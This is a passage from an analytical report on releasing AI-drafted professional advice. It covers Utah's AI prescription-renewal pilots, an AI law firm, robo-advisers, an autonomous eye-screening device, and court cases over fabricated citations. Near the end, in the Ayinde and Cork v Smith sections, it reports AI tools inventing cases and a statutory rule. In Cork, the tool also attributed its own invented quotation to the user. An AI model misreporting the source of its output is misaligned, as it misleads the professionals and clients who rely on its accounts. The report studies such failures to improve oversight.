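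A firm with enough trainees could also run its own trial. It would randomly assign half to draft without AI for their first six months, while the rest use AI from the start. After a year, both groups would review the same drafts, which contain planted errors, without AI. If those who began with AI catch as many errors as the others, the firm can drop the unaided period. If they catch fewer, it should not let them review work unsupervised until they have done the unaided drafting they missed.

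## Release advice without a professional reviewing each case

Even skilled reviewers protect only the clients whose files they read. Some firms and regulators now want full automation for certain kinds of advice. The two best-known attempts are Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, and Garfield, the English debt-recovery firm. Both started with a professional checking every output, so their early results are only indirect evidence about unreviewed advice. Automated investment services and an American eye-screening device have run without case-by-case review for years, so their history is more informative.

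### How Doctronic renews a prescription

In Utah, only licensed practitioners may prescribe medication, but a 2024 law lets the state temporarily suspend particular rules for one company while officials monitor the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the Doctronic pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in prescription renewal decisions.

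The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025 (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The system reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy.

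The system sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and send any of them to a doctor.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed practitioner has already prescribed the drug. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. It can renew about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), these exclude controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. They include antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

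Doctors are due to review less as the pilot goes on. Utah has since approved similar pilots for Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla, which prescribes acne treatments.

| Pilot | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews every case after issue | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% each month |
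| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Sample each week |

Press accounts of Doctronic's later phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Under the agreement, a doctor must review every case until the software has handled 1,250 patients. Checking 10% of cases in the second phase, when the software first acts without approval, would find about a tenth as many errors as checking them all.

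The 5% sample in the last phase can easily miss uncommon errors. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, the sample would contain 50 cases, and an error affecting 1% of renewals would have only about a 40% chance of appearing in it.

The state's requirements for agreement with doctors also differ between the two companies. Doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first threshold allows four disagreements, and a system with a true agreement rate of 95% would have less than a 1% chance of meeting it. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists this rate among the things to measure but sets no minimum.

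### Results from the first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

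The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so second opinions could raise the score but never lower it. The figure also doesn't show how often the first doctor approved a renewal too readily. In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, State of Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The best way to test that claim would be to have two doctors separately review a random share of all cases.

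Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, which gives them an interest in the result. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, a doctor reading its notes couldn't know about it. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which will be much more useful if the evaluators speak to some of the patients.

The sample was also small. If it covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have approved. The true rate of such renewals could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Not all of these would be harmful errors, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may still renew the drug once the result arrives. Even if doctors had found no errors in the first 250 patients, that would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, or above about 2% if they caught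 60% of errors.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. A doctor had approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the lack of reported serious incidents reflects the doctors' review as well as the AI's performance. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, Fierce Healthcare reported.

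Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told the same outlet that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found some of its escalations too cautious. The state says it is in no hurry to see that change. If the company makes the system less cautious, it should repeat the first phase, because the published results come from the more cautious version.

### The medical board's call for suspension

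On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects and new drug interactions. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

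The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This was a reasonable answer on whether patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's main objection, which applies most strongly to the later phases, when no doctor will approve renewals in advance. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

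In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement between the AI and reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. It opposed any later move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

The most serious clinical objection is that the system cannot access the doctor's record, and patients may not volunteer what it contains. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but the doctor's record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could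 change whether the drug is appropriate.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's records or give the patient a free video appointment. It instead recommended a weaker rule that the company must encourage patients to choose one of these options and record why they decline. One of its reasons was access, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may have no records to retrieve. Another was that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without seeing a full medical record.

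That comparison is only partly fair, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency refill usually covers a short gap. The office acknowledges that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. An automatic check for missing records would be a better compromise. Patients with a primary care provider could share their record or see a doctor, and only those with no record would renew without one.

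Criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards has already changed the list of drugs. The company and several clinicians working with the state had vetted the list before launch, but it included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In response to the criticism, the office proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for several other drugs. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test, even though the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need laboratory monitoring.

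### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot started on 5 October 2026 and goes further than Doctronic's, because the AI issues the first prescription. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. They then check in every week, and patients who aren't improving go to a clinician. This time, the state involved members of the medical board in developing the pilot.

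Unlike a renewal, a prescription from Nolla's AI does not start from a doctor's earlier decision, so Nolla limits the treatments instead. The AI may choose only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, from pathways approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, because several acne creams may be defensible for the same patient. But agreement about treatment does not show whether the AI would recognise a rash that only looks like acne.

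The first phase covers 100 patients, and 100 cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 3%. That may be enough for a cream with mild side effects, but it would be a poor basis for the treatments Nolla might add next. The company is exploring birth control, and its chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients as young as 13.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal law raises separate questions, such as whether the software is a medical device that needs approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company in another state, without a waiver like Utah's, could not rely on the FDA's position.

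### Garfield's checks and its record

Garfield also keeps to a narrow task, small debt claims with no case law, but it relies more on its client, who approves every step. The SRA spent eight months examining the firm before authorising it in May 2025.

Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, which is software that follows rules written in advance. According to Legal Futures, Garfield checks whether the creditor has left the claim too late, looks up whether the debtor appears solvent, and asks the client to confirm the facts in each letter. The letter tells the debtor that it comes from an AI system. If the debtor disputes the debt, Garfield asks the client about the debtor's reasons before drafting a reply.

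When Garfield.Law launched, its founder, the solicitor Philip Young, checked every document before it went out, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*. The Law Gazette pointed out that he could not keep this up if the service grew. In October 2025 he still said that a qualified solicitor checked each document. It is unclear whether the firm has since moved to checking only a sample of documents, as he planned.

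Garfield's recoveries and its win at trial are encouraging, but recoveries are a poor measure of drafting quality because many debtors pay as soon as they receive a formal letter. The most useful figure would be how many documents the solicitors had to correct before sending. Young told Legal Futures that the firm can "track mathematically" the quality of its results, so it may already have that figure. Publishing it would help the SRA and other firms judge when it is safe to check only a sample of documents.

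Debt recovery is a good task to automate partly because other people are likely to notice mistakes. The client knows what she invoiced, and the debtor has good reason to object to a wrong amount. Mistakes are less likely to be noticed if the debtor never replies. A court may then enter judgment with little scrutiny, as in Los Angeles, where judges approved claims with serious defects. A mistake would then harm the debtor, who isn't Garfield's client and never approved anything.

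### Automated investing and eye screening

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, have worked without case-by-case review for more than a decade. A customer answers questions about her goals, savings and tolerance for losses, and the software recommends or manages one of a small set of portfolios. Regulators allow this mainly by applying existing rules to the firm. In the UK, a recommendation must suit the customer whether a person or a program makes it. In the United States, the firm must register as an investment adviser and act in its clients' interests.

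Firms have not always met those conditions. In 2018 the FCA reviewed ten UK firms offering automated portfolio management or advice. It found that many described their fees unclearly and some did not properly assess customers' knowledge, goals or ability to bear losses. Without a proper assessment, a customer who can't afford to lose her savings may receive a risky portfolio even if the software follows its rules.

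Reviewing individual recommendations can miss problems like those in two American cases. In 2022 subsidiaries of Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that the firm's own analysis showed the amount of cash its robo-adviser held would lower customers' returns in most market conditions, and that the subsidiaries had not told customers this. Schwab made money by lending out the cash. In 2023 Betterment paid $9 million to settle charges over its automated tax service. Coding errors and undisclosed limits had cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in possible tax savings. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

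A reviewer who compared a Schwab portfolio with the firm's rules would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in the rules. Firms that automate advice therefore need someone to examine the service's design, including how the firm makes money from it. Automated investing is now an ordinary regulated business, and American providers manage hundreds of billions of dollars. A licensed service won't necessarily be profitable, though, and several banks have closed theirs, including UBS in the UK and JPMorgan in the United States.

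The best-tested example is IDx-DR, a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The result is either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to assess, the device gives no result.

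The FDA limited the device to one model of camera and to people aged 22 and over who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA also required evidence from a trial. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten sites. They decided in advance that the device had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%. An independent centre determined who had the disease, using better images than the device had.

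IDx-DR still missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next yearly test can catch a missed case. There is rarely a second chance to catch an error in a pension letter, so the same miss rate would be unacceptable there. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competing devices.

### Who gains from cheaper advice

The strongest argument for releasing advice unreviewed is that many people would otherwise get none. Mills puts the share of UK consumers who use traditional financial advice at 9%. Some of the rest don't need advice, but many need it and can't pay for it. They wouldn't have seen an adviser anyway, so comparing the software with a careful adviser is irrelevant in their case.

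Cheap services may not be able to afford case-by-case review. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, the review alone costs $5. The company could pay for that during a pilot, but not indefinitely at the current price.

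A randomised trial of eye screening supports the argument about access. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an automated test during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 22% of the second. A slightly less accurate test can find much more disease if far more people take it.

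Utah's evidence is weaker. Supporters of the pilot cite an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem, which includes people who can't afford the medicine. A renewal service would help only some of them. About three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

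Cheaper renewals may also mean fewer checks for other health problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for these checks. A patient who renews her blood pressure tablets without seeing a doctor might miss a check that would have found her diabetes. The evaluators should therefore count how often patients see a doctor, as well as how often they collect their tablets.

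Automated advice can benefit clients on average while seriously harming some of them, which the access argument leaves out. Suppose that sound automated advice is worth £300 to someone who would otherwise have none, and a material error costs her £4,000. The service does more good than harm on average if its error rate is below about 7%. At 5%, 1,000 clients gain a net £85,000 between them, but 50 of them lose £4,000 each. Compensation could make this fair if those 50 find out what went wrong and someone has to pay.

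### What clients can check for themselves

When no professional reviews the advice, the client is the last person who could notice an error, and she also supplies most of the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested how well people manage this. It randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use either one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a search engine. Each person worked on medical scenarios, trying to identify the condition and decide what to do, for example whether to seek emergency care.

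| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could identify the likely condition nearly every time, so most of that knowledge was lost in the conversation. A person might leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

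The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may ask better questions, so the size of the gap is out of date. The trial tested open conversations, whereas Doctronic's system asks a set series of questions and reads the drug from a photograph, which should prevent some of these failures. But a patient who doesn't realise that her new tiredness matters may still not mention it.

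The acceptance test described earlier runs a tool on complete files, which is like testing the models alone. Before letting the tool advise clients directly, a firm needs a second test, in which members of the public use the service from start to finish. Some could play clients from closed files, receiving the facts in everyday language and deciding what to type. The firm would then measure what they concluded they should do, because people can misunderstand accurate advice.

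The trial is another reason not to treat a client's approval as a check on the professional analysis. Approval is more useful for checking facts the client knows better than the firm does, such as whether she sent an invoice for £900.

### Conditions for release and the evidence for them

The same few conditions recur in these services, though not every service has all of them.

| Condition | Example | Evidence that it protects clients |
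|---|---|---|
| Narrow task with listed exclusions | Doctronic's drug list | Indirect: outside clinicians found a drug to remove |
| Fixed set of permitted outputs | Two results from the eye device | Prevents invented treatments, but nobody has tested its effect separately |
| Escalation to a professional | Doctronic's 28% of cases | Partly measured: most escalations were appropriate, but the number of missed cases is uncertain |
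| Independent test before release | Trial of the eye device | Strong for accuracy |
| Full review that shrinks in stages | All three Utah pilots in the table | No published results from the later stages |
| A licensed person or firm that answers | Garfield's named solicitors | May help clients obtain redress; no evidence of fewer errors |
| Client approval | Every step of a Garfield claim | Useful for facts the client knows, weak for expert analysis |

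Only the independent test has good evidence behind it, but it is also the condition that companies most often skip, partly because a small law firm can't afford a trial with hundreds of participants. During the period of full review, the firm could run a cheaper version by giving a random tenth of its cases to an outside professional, who would work from the client's original papers without seeing the AI's answer. After 3,000 cases, the firm would have 300 independent comparisons. If the outside professional found no errors and missed none, that would be enough to rule out an error rate above about 1%.

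The case for a narrow scope is stronger than the table suggests, because a narrow scope makes the other conditions easier to meet. A tester can cover most of what happens in a debt claim under £10,000, but not everything a pension client might ask. Companies have a commercial reason to widen the scope once the first version works. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned of this "scope creep" in a commentary described by TechTarget. Each new drug or type of claim should therefore start with full review, even if the rest of the service has moved to sampling.

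Accountability differs between these services more than their similar descriptions of oversight suggest. Garfield's solicitors answer to their regulator for everything the system produces. Utah has agreed not to take certain disciplinary action against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription renewed by AI, but injured patients can still sue the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

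Before a firm stops reviewing every case, it should write down what would make it start again. Utah can end a pilot at any time for any reason, which is a useful power but gives officials no guidance on when to use it. A better rule would name the triggers, such as two material errors in a month's sample, one serious injury or any change of model.

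## Assign responsibility, keep records and tell the client

A firm's regulator will expect a person or a firm to answer for the advice, whether the firm reviews every case or none. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August, reminds solicitors that AI has no legal personality and that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action.

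The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. These reports are not findings of misuse, and a misuse rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how much work solicitors do with AI. They also cover only errors that someone noticed. Errors in letters of advice are probably noticed less often than errors in court citations, because few clients look up the law behind the advice, while judges look up the cases that lawyers cite to them.

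### Who answers in each profession

Several solicitors can be responsible for the same letter. The solicitor who sends it must provide a competent service, her supervisor stays accountable for her work, and the firm must have effective systems and controls. Buying an AI tool does not transfer any of these duties to its supplier.

In UK auditing, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, both keep full responsibility for the quality of the audit, according to the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. Under the FRC's full *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, the amount of review depends partly on what the firm has done beforehand. A lighter review may be enough if the tool has performed consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are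 a weaker guide to the results, so reviewers may need to do more.

The FRC accepts that an auditor might use a tool with a higher risk of faulty output if it lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. For example, software that reads every contract could make more mistakes per contract than a person who reads only 30, and still find more of the problems. This makes sense for an opinion on a whole set of accounts, but it would do little to help a client who relies on one letter if that letter is wrong.

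In UK finance, a regulator can also act against a named senior manager if the firm broke a rule in her part of the business and she did not do what someone in her position could reasonably have done to prevent it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard finds it hard to say what this requires for AI, but looks to older cases about IT systems. In 2023, for instance, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 after the bank's disastrous move to a new IT platform. He had not done enough to make sure the bank checked that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's accuracy figures without testing the tool would be taking a similar risk.

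In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on individual accountability, Linklaters reports. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), in which it reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

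HCR Law asks whether a senior manager needs to understand a tool's more complex features or only its general purpose. If the tool is used for advice, it would be more useful for her to know what material errors it makes on the firm's own files and how often. A bill before Parliament in July would remove some of the regime's more prescriptive requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

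In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, national guidance for lawyers on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules. It applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication, supervision and reasonable fees to their use of these tools. Like the FRC, it allows less review when a lawyer has already tested the tool. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a small set of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily reread every contract in the full set.

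### Five fake cases in *Ayinde*

The leading English judgment on AI and lawyers' duties is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ayinde had challenged the council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. The trainee barrister who drafted his grounds cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the statute required the council to house him during the review, when it only allowed the council to do so.

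The barrister could have looked the cases up for free on the National Archives website. The law centre that had instructed her did not check them either, because it had never routinely checked barristers' citations. The council's solicitor did check, and wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases.

The law centre handled this warning badly. It asked the barrister for copies of the cases and received none. In March it still sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor's only changes were to replace "me" and "I" with "we".

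A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required referrals to their regulators. In June 2025 two judges considered whether to go further. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the grounds, though she accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The court thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her training. They referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators.

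In a second case that the court heard alongside Ayinde's, the client had used AI to do the legal research himself and his solicitor had relied on it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court held the solicitor responsible anyway. It also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures to prevent such errors, and warned that judges would ask in future whether they had done so.

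### An invented rule in *Cork v Smith*

In the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the same kind of error got past three solicitors at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm. Pinsent Masons had made a routine, unopposed application to transfer insolvency cases from a practitioner who was changing firms. The judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator from liability.

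| Stage | What happened | What would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Research, 20 March | A junior solicitor asked the firm's AI tool, which invented a paragraph of the insolvency rules and advised checking it | Reading the rule online |
| Report to a senior associate, 20 March | The junior passed on the text without mentioning AI; the senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none | Opening the rule, or asking where the text came from |
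| Approval, 30 March | The partner took the text at face value; the senior associate gave the letter a cursory review because he had approved it | Opening the rule |
| Final minutes, 30 March | The tool again advised checking the wording; the junior removed the quotation marks and sent the letter | Reading the rule, or telling a supervisor about the doubt |
| Reply to the judge's challenge, 14 April | The junior pasted in the real rule and the tool's answer confirmed that the quoted words were not there; the firm told the court they were a "summary" | Asking the junior how the first letter came about |

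If three reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, only 6.4% would get past all of them (0.4³). These three were far from independent, because the senior associate relied on the partner, and both relied on a junior colleague who relied on the tool. A firm should therefore assign each check to one person, such as looking up the statute, instead of counting how many people approve the letter.

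Pinsent Masons already had a sensible AI policy, which required a qualified person to check the accuracy of AI-assisted work. But neither supervisor knew that the junior had used AI for the letters, and the senior associate said she had not heard of AI hallucinations at the time. A line at the top of each draft saying whether AI produced any of it would have helped, although both supervisors should have checked a quotation from statute regardless of who found it.

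The judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm referred itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead him. He thought contempt proceedings against the junior would be disproportionate and left the question of the junior's honesty to the SRA. He also said he might have taken no further action if the firm had explained and apologised properly when he first challenged it.

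Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the ruling alarmed many law firm leaders because most earlier cases had involved individuals using AI with little oversight. A firm can prepare by choosing someone other than a document's author to take over when a court or client questions it.

### What the file should record

Records made a large difference in both cases. The first judge in *Ayinde* had reason to think the law centre's paralegal wrote the March email, because it went out in her name. Notes of her calls and internal emails later proved that she had followed instructions throughout, and the court cleared her completely. The barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show where the citations came from.

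In *Cork*, the firm produced 59 pages of the junior's exchanges with the AI tool. They were embarrassing because the advice to check the rule appeared in them again and again. But they also contained the junior's instruction that "we dont want to mislead", which helped persuade the judge that the cause might be carelessness rather than dishonesty.

For the pension letter, a useful record could be this short:

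| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Drafting tool, version 4.2 | Finding other letters if that version proves faulty |
| Sources | Both schemes' terms, the fact-find and a phone call | Seeing what the draft did and did not take into account |
| Reviewer | The adviser's name and the documents she opened | Confirming that a qualified person checked it |
| Changes made | Added the guaranteed income, which the draft omitted | Measuring the tool's errors |
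| Reason for the level of review | Full review, because the client could lose a secure income | Explaining the decision later |

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests similar entries for audit files, along with the data or prompts the team entered and why it thought the tool was suitable. Firms can keep material about testing and training centrally. If a supplier updates a tool without version numbers, the firm should record how it makes sure the tool is still suitable. The file may need less about the tool if the auditor has checked every output against its source. By the same reasoning, a list of the cases a solicitor opened to check the output is more useful than her prompts.

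When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets the team decide whether to record every run or only the last. Keeping only the last is risky because it can leave out the disagreement a reviewer most needs to see. If three runs flag a contract and the fourth does not, the file would contain no record of the three flags. The team should at least record any run that gave a materially different answer.

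Records also take time. In the earlier example, AI saved an adviser an average of 13 minutes per letter, so a ten-minute record would use up most of that saving. Software can fill in the version, the sources and the time, so the adviser only has to write a line or two about what she changed and why. The FRC warns that too much documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more.

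A record kept only to protect the firm is usually a ticked box reading "AI output reviewed". It is quick to complete and looks reassuring, but it doesn't show what the reviewer checked. A useful record includes mistakes and doubts, which a client's lawyers might later read. For example, a log showing that the tool omitted guarantees from six letters also shows that the firm knew about the problem. Managers may therefore prefer to record less, but then they can't spot repeated errors or warn the other clients affected. A firm can test whether its log is useful by asking when somebody last used it to change the tool, the instructions or the level of review.

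### What to tell the client

The professions differ more on disclosure than on responsibility.

| Profession | What to tell the client about AI |
|---|---|
| Solicitors, England and Wales | The SRA's notice sets no general duty to mention it |
| Lawyers, United States | Under Opinion 512, answer if asked, and raise it if AI will influence a significant decision in the case |
| Financial advisers, United Kingdom | The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes, could steer them towards openness, in Linklaters' view |
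| Auditors, United Kingdom | In the FRC's example, the firm gets a company's permission before testing a tool on its data |
| Doctors, California | AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information must say so, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them |

Under California's rule, patients learn whether a professional read the message, which they cannot find out for themselves. But a clinic can avoid the notice with a very quick review. A general statement that "we may use AI" is less useful, because the client learns nothing from it about her own letter. The pension adviser could write that software drafted the letter, that she checked it against both schemes' terms, and that it assumes a certain income, mortgage and state of health. The client, who knows those facts best, can then correct any that are wrong.

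Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the risk. The pension client can agree to share her own details, but her consent alone does not cover her husband's illness, which is his information too.

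### How confidentiality limits the choice of tool

Putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT can breach confidentiality, because the supplier may store the text or train on it. The SRA warns that the client may also permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret from opponents and the court. In a 2026 immigration case that the SRA cites, a tribunal said that using an open tool in this way places the letters "on the internet in the public domain". That is too strong as a technical description, since other users cannot normally read what someone types.

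A paid tool can still expose client data. The SRA wants firms to check that the data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised outsiders cannot see it, that nobody trains a model on it without proper authority, and that the supplier does not keep it longer than necessary. Opinion 512 also warns that a tool that learns from one client's file might reveal its contents to others in the firm who should not see them.

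These conditions may rule out the model that did best in testing. If the firm chooses a weaker model with better terms, it must repeat the acceptance test on that model. The firm should also warn clients about their own use of chatbots. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not privileged.

### Who benefits from the time saved

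A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she works. If she spends 15 minutes giving a tool the information for a court document, Opinion 512 lets her charge for that time and for the time she spends checking the draft. At $300 an hour, a letter that takes her an hour to write unaided would cost the client $300. If she instead spends ten minutes giving the tool information and 25 checking its draft, the letter would cost $175. But if the draft is useless and she then writes the letter herself, she will have worked 95 minutes, which comes to $475. A fair firm would charge no more than $300, because the client should not pay for the firm's failed attempt to use the tool.

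Fixed fees are more contentious. Opinion 512 suggests that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The Virginia state bar's later Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 disagrees, treating time as only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable. Virginia has the better argument where the client agreed a price for a result and the lawyer still bears the risk of getting it wrong. UK financial advisers often charge a percentage of the client's investments, so saving time does not automatically reduce the fee. However, the Consumer Duty requires the price to be fair value.

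How a firm charges also affects how carefully people check. The client pays for each extra minute of review under hourly billing, but under a fixed fee that minute reduces the firm's profit. A firm that charges fixed fees should therefore decide the minimum amount of review before setting the price.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

All these rules assume that the responsible person had some control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, questioned that assumption in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human often absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

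One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency. A reviewer is in a similar position if she no longer drafts letters and gets only the cases the software cannot handle.

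One reply is that professionals, unlike those pilots, can decline to use the tool or refuse to sign, and *Cork* supports this. The junior had plenty of time to read one rule, and the tool's answers recommended reading it. The blame also extended beyond the junior, since the judge named the partner, the senior associate and the firm but not the junior. There was still a hint of Elish's problem in the exchanges. When the junior asked where the quotation had come from, the tool attributed it to the junior, although the tool had invented it ten days earlier.

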